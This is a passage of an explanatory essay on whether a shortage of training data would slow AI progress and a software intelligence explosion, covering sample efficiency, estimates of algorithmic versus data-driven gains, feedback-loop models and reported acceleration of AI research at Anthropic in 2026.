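Children can ask about things they don't know, such as whether a whale is a fish, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next, much of which it can already predict.

A learner who chooses her own questions can need far fewer examples. Suppose she has to find a dividing line on a scale with 1,000 steps. If she can ask about any point, she can halve the remaining range each time and find the line with 10 questions. If she gets examples at random points, she needs roughly 2,000 to locate it as precisely. Most of language isn't this simple, and a learner has to know what she doesn't know to ask a good question.

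Many BabyLM entrants ordered their training text from easy to hard, but this didn't improve results consistently. Using the model's mistakes to select what it practised had a larger effect, and the 2025 winner in the smaller track used this method. But the method could only select words from text the model already had, whereas a child can ask for information that nobody has given her yet.

### What evolution could pass on

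Evolution may give children a head start. Their ancestors adapted to the world over hundreds of millions of years, and some people regard this as a very long training run, with childhood as a short final stage. On this view, it is unfair to compare a newborn with an untrained network.

Evolution could pass on a learning method and some useful starting structure, but the genome is too small to hold a body of training data or anything like a fully trained language model. It has about 3 billion letters that carry 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. At 4 bytes per token, Llama 3's training text takes up 60 terabytes, 80,000 times as much. Even a trained model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision.

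The structure a learner starts with can still matter a great deal. A foal can stand soon after birth, and Frank cites proposals that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children also need inborn constraints on grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Children rarely hear sentences that would rule out a simpler approach, moving the first "is", yet they learn the correct rule.

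Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on about as many words as a child hears do barely better than chance at forming questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 million words to 50 million didn't help. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. This result fits Chomsky's argument, so today's small models haven't refuted it. But the result doesn't establish the argument either, because the models also lack a child's senses, conversations and much else.

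If evolution mostly supplied a learning method, the time it took is evidence of how hard such a method is to find, but it is weak evidence of how much data the method needs once found.

### Using computing power in place of data

Developers can also try to make models learn more from each word by using more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies training with no limit on computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a child in a talkative home hears by age 13.

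The usual approach of enlarging the model and repeating the text soon failed because the models began to memorise. The researchers countered this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that the network keeps mainly the patterns that many examples support. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss of a model with $N$ billion parameters followed

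$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

No single model, however large, would get below 3.43, but the researchers did so by averaging the predictions of three models with only 300 million parameters each. Models that start from different random numbers pick up somewhat different patterns from the same text, and averaging combines those patterns.

Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a group of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, and that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

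These gains require a lot of computation. Each of the five models was 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text, so a single pass with all five took 700 times the arithmetic of a compute-optimal run. The researchers compressed eight smaller models into one and kept 83 percent of the improvement, but this reduces the computation needed to run the model, not to train it. With 100 trillion tokens, a model 140 times the optimal size would have 700 trillion parameters. The method is therefore better suited to fields with little data than to general pre-training.

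In one such field, mathematics, Kim and colleagues continued training eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens. Together the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But about half the improvement over an ordinary run on 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which the 73-billion-token run didn't get.

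Closing a 120,000-fold gap would take about seven independent fivefold gains. Yu and Xiong's rewriting method gave a similar gain, but the two gains may overlap, since both methods make a model learn the same documents more thoroughly. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also explores networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

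### Learning from the prompt

Language models already learn efficiently in one setting, when the examples are in the prompt. If a prompt shows three customer complaints and the department that should handle each, a model can often match a fourth to the right department. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Ordinary training needs many more examples because each one changes the parameters only slightly. A large change might damage what the network had learned from other text. An example in the prompt, by contrast, remains available in full, and the network can compare it with the new case. One known mechanism, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story mentions Captain Zelbrandt once, the model can predict "Zelbrandt" after the next "Captain".

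The network has also learned in advance which tasks are plausible. Suppose its training leaves $M$ equally likely interpretations of a prompt, and each example rules out half of the remaining ones. It then needs about $\log_2 M$ examples to find the right one, or about 20 if $M$ is a million. An untrained network would have to rule out far more possibilities, including every way of misunderstanding the words.

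So far, models have needed huge amounts of text before they could learn efficiently from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't do so reliably, and they cite research in which induction heads developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM budget. Yet Frank notes that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

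In-context learning is the more relevant comparison for learning a job, because a new employee already has decades of experience, much as a model already has its pre-training. But unlike an employee, who remembers last month's mistakes, a model loses what it learned once the examples leave its input. Forethought expects that models will need to store internal "thoughts" as well as words, so that they can build up new concepts as they work. It thinks this will probably succeed, but learning to sort complaints from three examples is weak evidence that a model could learn a profession this way.

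### What human learning proves

People can learn a language from 100 million words. Forethought takes this as evidence that an equally efficient algorithm is possible, and expects a software intelligence explosion to fit many years of the search for one into a single year.

Children learn with a body, parents and an evolved brain, so their example doesn't show that a network could learn as much from text alone. It also doesn't show how long researchers would take to find a better learning method. People could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The small size of the genome suggests that a good learning method has a short description, but there are about $10^{301}$ possible descriptions of just 1,000 bits, so researchers need some way to tell which directions are promising.

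Researchers do have advantages over evolution, which could test a change only over the course of an animal's life. A 300-million-parameter model can make 16 passes through 200 million tokens in about four hours on one chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run 600,000 such experiments a day. Frank also points out that data efficiency hasn't been a priority, because increasing scale worked so well. Kim and colleagues got their gains from weight decay and averaging, both old techniques, which suggests that researchers haven't yet tried other easy improvements.

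AI programs have also learned from little data in narrow areas. EfficientZero, a 2021 program that Forethought cites, reached human-level scores on Atari games after about two hours of play by learning a model of each game and practising inside it. Language and work are much broader, and a program can't learn a reliable model of a customer as easily as one of a video game.

The BabyLM results seem less encouraging, since the 2024 winner was still ahead in the larger track a year later. But only four teams entered that track in 2025, so this is weak evidence of what thousands of automated researchers could achieve. A more serious problem is that a method that works on a small amount of text may not help a large model. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens. The human example doesn't show whether automated researchers would need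 six months or thirty years to find a method that closes the gap.

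## How much past software progress came from better data

Forecasts that automated researchers could fit many years of discoveries into one start from how fast people have been improving AI software. Eth and Davidson compare two growth rates to estimate the returns parameter $r$, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate:

$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_R}$$

Here $g_S$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year, and $g_R$ is the number of times cumulative research effort does. For image recognition, the central estimate of $g_S/g_R$ is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 for AI software in general, because the image recognition estimate leaves out new abilities and improvements made after pre-training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a period with fixed hardware.

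The image recognition estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it attributes every gain to them, including any that came from data other people wrote.

### How fast software has improved

Anson Ho reviewed the estimates of software progress for Epoch AI in 2026. In most of them, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year, but their error bars run from 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

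One way to estimate the rate of software progress is to measure how quickly training compute falls among models with similar test scores. Researchers have few models to compare because companies often don't disclose training compute and tests soon become too easy to be useful. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million.

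Other estimates use statistical models, which need strong assumptions. In a 2024 paper, Ho and his co-authors assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this could have made their estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training. In addition, some companies train models specifically to do well on the tests.

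Ho still thinks severalfold progress each year is likely, partly because different methods give similar estimates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both are Transformers, and their designs aren't very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, and much from a few designs whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

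### Millidge's case for data

In an August 2025 blog post, Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

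Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The first child will score higher even if both are equally bright. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions. If he is right, some measured progress comes from matching training data to the tests, and that progress is useful only if the tests resemble the work people want done.

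Millidge says he is drawing on experience and has no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also combines better data with more data, and training on more data takes more compute, which doesn't count as software progress.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another's output, makes the contribution of better data even harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain only because the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. A company can use distillation to copy its best model with little compute, but this doesn't make the best model better. However, some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

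### Designs that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined network design as a source of the gains. They trained small Transformers with and without newer features and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one.

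The researchers extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would make training 352 times as efficient. Adopting the compute-optimal rule for dividing compute between model size and data would add a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that gain in logarithmic terms. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

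When a design works better at larger scales, adding compute can make software seem to improve even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same modern Transformer design with more compute each year, the design's efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who applied the 63 percent figure to a period of fixed hardware would be extrapolating growth that came from adding hardware.

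The study didn't test different training data. It also stops at 2023, before the first reasoning models, and its largest network had 29 million parameters. Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers measured loss on ordinary text, but Millidge's claim is about skills such as answering math questions. Data that greatly improved those skills might barely change a model's loss on ordinary text, so the results don't contradict his claim.

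### Testing data and design separately

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data to settle the matter. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published a small version of this experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model design and one public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of design and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

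Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Making both changes multiplied efficiency by about 15 over the whole period, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so some of the benefit must overlap. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about nine-tenths of the total gain if the overlap is credited to data, and about half if it is credited to design.

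The largest of these runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Many design improvements help mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, and a small experiment can't show that benefit.

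The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the older web pages that GPT-2 had mostly learned from. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist of ordinary English questions. The two collections might have ranked differently on a programming test.

Even if most of the gain came from data, it may not have depended on human experts. The newer collections are mostly better selections from the same archive of web pages. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this kind of selection closer to an algorithmic improvement. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, he said researchers can study it "with some GPUs" and don't need expert data. Automated researchers could filter the text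 in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the filter that produced the best model.

Patel takes a different view in his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, where he says that data from human experts underlies most of today's progress. His experiment with Han doesn't test this claim, because it didn't include expert demonstrations, synthetic data or RL. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the past two years came from RL, and nobody has published a similar experiment on it.

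### What companies spend on data

Spending gives a rough idea of how much AI companies rely on human experts. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, says there are no good statistics, but cites estimates from investors and insiders that AI laboratories spend over $10 billion a year on data, most of it from about five companies. Gartner's much lower forecast of $6.48 billion worldwide in 2027 presumably covers a narrower market.

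Practice environments for RL are a large expense. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Companies spend far more on computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the year before.

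Growth in data spending is harder to establish. Millidge guesses that it could be growing three- to fourfold a year, but says he doesn't have enough data to be confident. Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. That would be 2.3-fold growth, but it is one company's forecast. For comparison, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

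Spending also doesn't show how much each kind of data contributes. Filtering web pages is cheap compared with hiring bankers to demonstrate their work, yet better-filtered collections brought most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment.

### What this does to the feedback loop

Herbie Bradley has proposed that forecasters model spending on data as a separate input to AI progress. A simple way to do this is

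$$g_S = a\,g_R + b\,g_D$$

where $g_D$ is the number of times data spending doubles in a year, and $a$ and $b$ measure the returns to research and to data.

Suppose software efficiency rises tenfold a year, and a forecaster who credits all of this to research estimates that the return to research, $r$, is 1.5. If half the gain, in logarithmic terms, came from data that people supplied, research alone raised efficiency by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, each year. The return to research is then 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for progress to accelerate. Each doubling of efficiency would take 26 percent more time than the one before, instead of 21 percent less as the forecaster's estimate implies. Even if people kept supplying data at their usual pace, this wouldn't make progress accelerate.

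The result depends on which growth rate the forecaster used to estimate $r$. Epoch AI notes that some estimates assume software efficiency rises only threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings, whereas a tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings. If tenfold is correct and research effort grew as fast as the forecaster thought, an $r$ of 1.5 based on the threefold rate should have been about 3.1. Removing half of that for human-supplied data lowers it to about 1.6, and progress would still accelerate.

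The loss also applies only to data work that needs people. With $r = 1.5$, the loop still accelerates if that work produced less than a third of past gains. If data produced half the gains and AI could do 60 percent of the data work, people would be needed for only a fifth of the gains, and $r$ would be 1.2. So it matters a lot whether past gains came from filtering, which AI could take over, or from experts' unwritten knowledge.

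But even if AI could do all the data work, $r$ might not return to 1.5. If data spending doubled twice for every doubling of research effort, $b$ in the example is 0.375 and the combined return is 1.125. In that case, past progress would have benefited from an input that grew faster than research effort, and automated researchers would have to increase both.

Better data could also help AI self-improvement, because improving data may depend less on ever larger training runs than developing new designs does. Ho suggests that even with fixed hardware, AI systems might improve quickly by building better RL environments. Overall, he thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before his review, and gives about a 15 percent chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year.

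Davidson expects losing human-supplied data to affect the loop differently from the worked example. In the Forethought article, he suggests that each step might take 50 percent longer. This would leave $r$ unchanged, because every step would slow by the same proportion. For $r$ to fall, better data would have to become progressively harder to produce as AI improved, or stop contributing altogether. Past software progress can't show which will happen, because companies were still getting much of their better data from human writing and expertise.

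## Whether a data shortage delays human-level AI or slows what follows

As Transformer points out, the two sides of this debate disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side expects this to begin within months of AI taking over AI research, and the other expects it to take five years, 20 years or longer. A data shortage could cause such a delay in three ways, with very different consequences.

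Suppose that with unlimited data, AI would match human researchers in 2028 and become far better than them a year later. If a data shortage only delayed the start, AI might match them in 2032 and still take just a year to become far better. If the shortage slowed later progress but still let it accelerate, that second step might take 18 months. If it stopped progress from accelerating, AI might match human researchers in 2028 and then improve for decades at a steady or falling pace.

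### When a slower climb still accelerates

Davidson thinks a data shortage will slow AI progress, but that progress will still accelerate. In a footnote to the Forethought article, he imagines that without a shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a shortage, these stages might take six months and a month and a half. Each would take 50 percent longer, but the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

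The same arithmetic works for a longer series. If the first step takes one unit of time and each later step takes 70 percent as long as the one before, the whole climb takes

$$1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.7} \approx 3.3$$

If every step takes 50 percent longer, the total time rises to 5, but each step is still shorter than the last. If the slowdown factor instead grows by 50 percent at each step, each step takes $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$ times as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

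| Effect of the shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 3.3 |
| Every step 50 percent longer | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 50 percent longer from step 3 onwards | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 4.2 |
| 50 percent longer, then 25, then 12.5 and so on | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| Handicap grows by half at each step | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.74 | No limit |

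When models pass the human-quality ceiling, Davidson expects roughly the effect of a handicap that begins at step 3. Step 3 then takes slightly longer than step 2, so people might conclude that the acceleration had ended, although step 4 would be faster again.

How much the handicap must grow to stop the acceleration depends on the returns parameter $r$. If each step is one doubling of software efficiency and takes 70 percent as long as the one before, $r$ is about 2. The handicap would then have to grow about 32-fold while software became 1,000 times as efficient. If $r$ were 1.2, threefold growth over the same range would be enough. Davidson's conclusion is therefore much safer if the feedback loop is strong to begin with.

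### Whether the handicap would grow

Davidson expects the handicap to be the same at every step above the ceiling, because none of those steps can draw on a stock of better human data. This reasoning rules out only one way the handicap could grow from step to step.

Research tasks might get longer, for example. If testing a research decision goes from taking a day to taking a week, the same chips give a model a seventh as many results to learn from. Errors could also build up as each generation of models learned from text further removed from what people had checked, as in the work on model collapse. Experiments would correct many of these errors in AI research, but fewer in work that is harder to test.

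Other changes would shrink the handicap. Text that AI writes about a discovery stays available, so later generations of AI need new material only about newer discoveries. Forethought, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, expects AI to eventually learn new paradigms much better than people do. Thousands of AI copies could read everything about a new technique and practise it in parallel, when no person could yet have ten years' experience with it. Davidson also thinks that rewarding the steps of a long task, not only its result, could bring a large, one-time increase in useful data.

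Davidson also considers the possibility that progress accelerates more than expected once models pass the ceiling. Data might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, then stop getting harder once models are above it. Estimates of $r$ from past software progress would then be too low, because they would include the growing difficulty. He finds a sudden change more plausible, because he sees a sharp difference between getting good data from people and constructing it from scratch.

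In AI research, the handicap seems more likely to shrink than to grow, provided that AI becomes a more efficient learner over time. If it doesn't, every major discovery will need its own large set of generated examples, and later sets may be harder to produce than earlier ones.

### A late start with more hardware

If a data shortage delayed the start of rapid self-improvement, companies would keep adding chips in the meantime, so AI might improve faster once it began. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year delay would provide 36 times as much hardware for running automated researchers and their experiments. If this made research only six times as fast, a year's progress would take two months. AI would still reach the same level more than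 two years later than without the delay, but people would have much less time to react once self-improvement started.

Cunningham and colleagues don't make this argument themselves, but an appendix to their paper describes a mechanism that would support it. Some algorithms help only in large training runs. In an extreme version, an AI system's capability is

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If $A = 100$ and $T = 10$, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Ten times the compute would raise capability to 10,000. Automated researchers who arrived early might have to wait for more chips before their best ideas were useful, while those who arrived late could use them immediately.

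The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that early researchers would be stuck. People may have developed algorithms for large training runs because compute was growing quickly. Researchers with fixed hardware would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Human researchers would also keep making discoveries during the delay, which would leave harder ones for AI and offset some of the benefit of the extra chips.

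### Capabilities since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. During that time, prominent people in the field announced that text had run out, and the largest published training sets stopped growing at their earlier rate. Companies have evidently kept improving their models without ever-larger collections of text.

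The shortage may still have had an effect that the trend doesn't show. Forethought suggests that a lack of good internet text held back progress in 2025, and that new techniques such as RL made up for it. The index would look much the same if there had been no shortage and RL had helped less.

Growth in computing power also accounts for much of the rise. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling either training compute or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 or 10 points, and a threefold annual gain in software efficiency would add about 7. Together these slightly exceed the observed rise. In a software explosion, with hardware fixed, only the software gains would remain. The index is therefore good evidence that a shortage of text hasn't stopped progress towards human-level AI, but weak evidence about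 how fast AI would improve afterwards.

### Research speed at Anthropic

If missing data were seriously delaying the automation of AI research, AI should be speeding up work at the leading companies only a little. At Anthropic, it seems to be speeding up work a lot. The company's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross it and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. By September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

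METR found a larger effect after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, which may be why Epoch AI's index still looks steady.

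METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this judgement on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

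METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, presumably including a shortage of data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the training data still comes from people rather than AI.

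Published figures show that individual work has sped up far more than overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Staff using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models improve only about twice as fast. A shortage of data could be part of what holds progress back, but Davidson's rough assumptions would produce a similar gap even with unlimited data, because half the progress in his model comes from computing power.

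### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They take $r$ to be 1, so a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

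To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 percent per point, so the loop has a little over half the required strength. Naam's estimate of a five- to tenfold shortfall is much more pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

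Data affects this calculation through $r$. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort still grows threefold, $r$ is about 2.1. Each point would then need to add only about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But if half of that software progress, in logarithmic terms, came from data that people supplied, the requirement would return to almost 15 percent. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on poorly known numbers, including how much human data contributes.

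The paper also describes how AI could accelerate at some skills and not others. "Narrow" skills, such as finding better algorithms, feed back into AI research, while the economy depends on broader ones. If those broader skills lack data, each new algorithm may improve them less than the last. This is close to Reed's prediction. A shortage could then leave AI research accelerating while AI improved only slowly at management or politics.

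AI might also speed up only part of AI research. Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and making that part even cheaper saves little more. Similarly, if AI couldn't improve data gathering, progress might speed up for a while and then stall.

### Telling a data limit from a compute limit

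A shortage of computing power could have many of the same effects. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines a standard economic model in which researchers and computing power can only partly replace each other. If the model uses one estimate from manufacturing, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold on today's chips. He thinks the limit is probably above thirtyfold, partly because better software lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware. Similarly, a more efficient learner would get more out of the same data.

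One test shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a slowdown. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' spending covered their own running costs and their experiments, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The agents may have lacked examples of how people find harder improvements, or they may have been bad at long tasks.

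Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish what they spend on data. A company could separate the two limits by adding fresh data from human experts to the resources varied in the experiment.

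| What a team gets more of | If compute is the limit | If human data is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large gain | Small gain, unless it can generate useful data |
| Fresh expert data | Small gain | Large gain |
| AI researchers | Small gain | Gain only if they can replace the experts |

A longer experiment could test whether the handicap stays the same from round to round. A company could have two groups of automated researchers, with the same chips, improve small models over several rounds. To imitate the human-quality ceiling, one group would get only undergraduate-level data, while the other would also get experts' work. If the first group took 1.5 times as long in every round, the handicap would be constant. If it took 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.4 times as long, the handicap would be growing fast enough to end the acceleration in the earlier example. The automated researchers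 would have to be models that had never learned from the experts' work, which would make them worse at research.

A company could measure the paradigm tax by training a model on text that never mentions the Transformer, giving it the original paper, and counting how many more examples it needs before it can do useful research with the design. Repeating this with later inventions would show whether more capable models need fewer examples.
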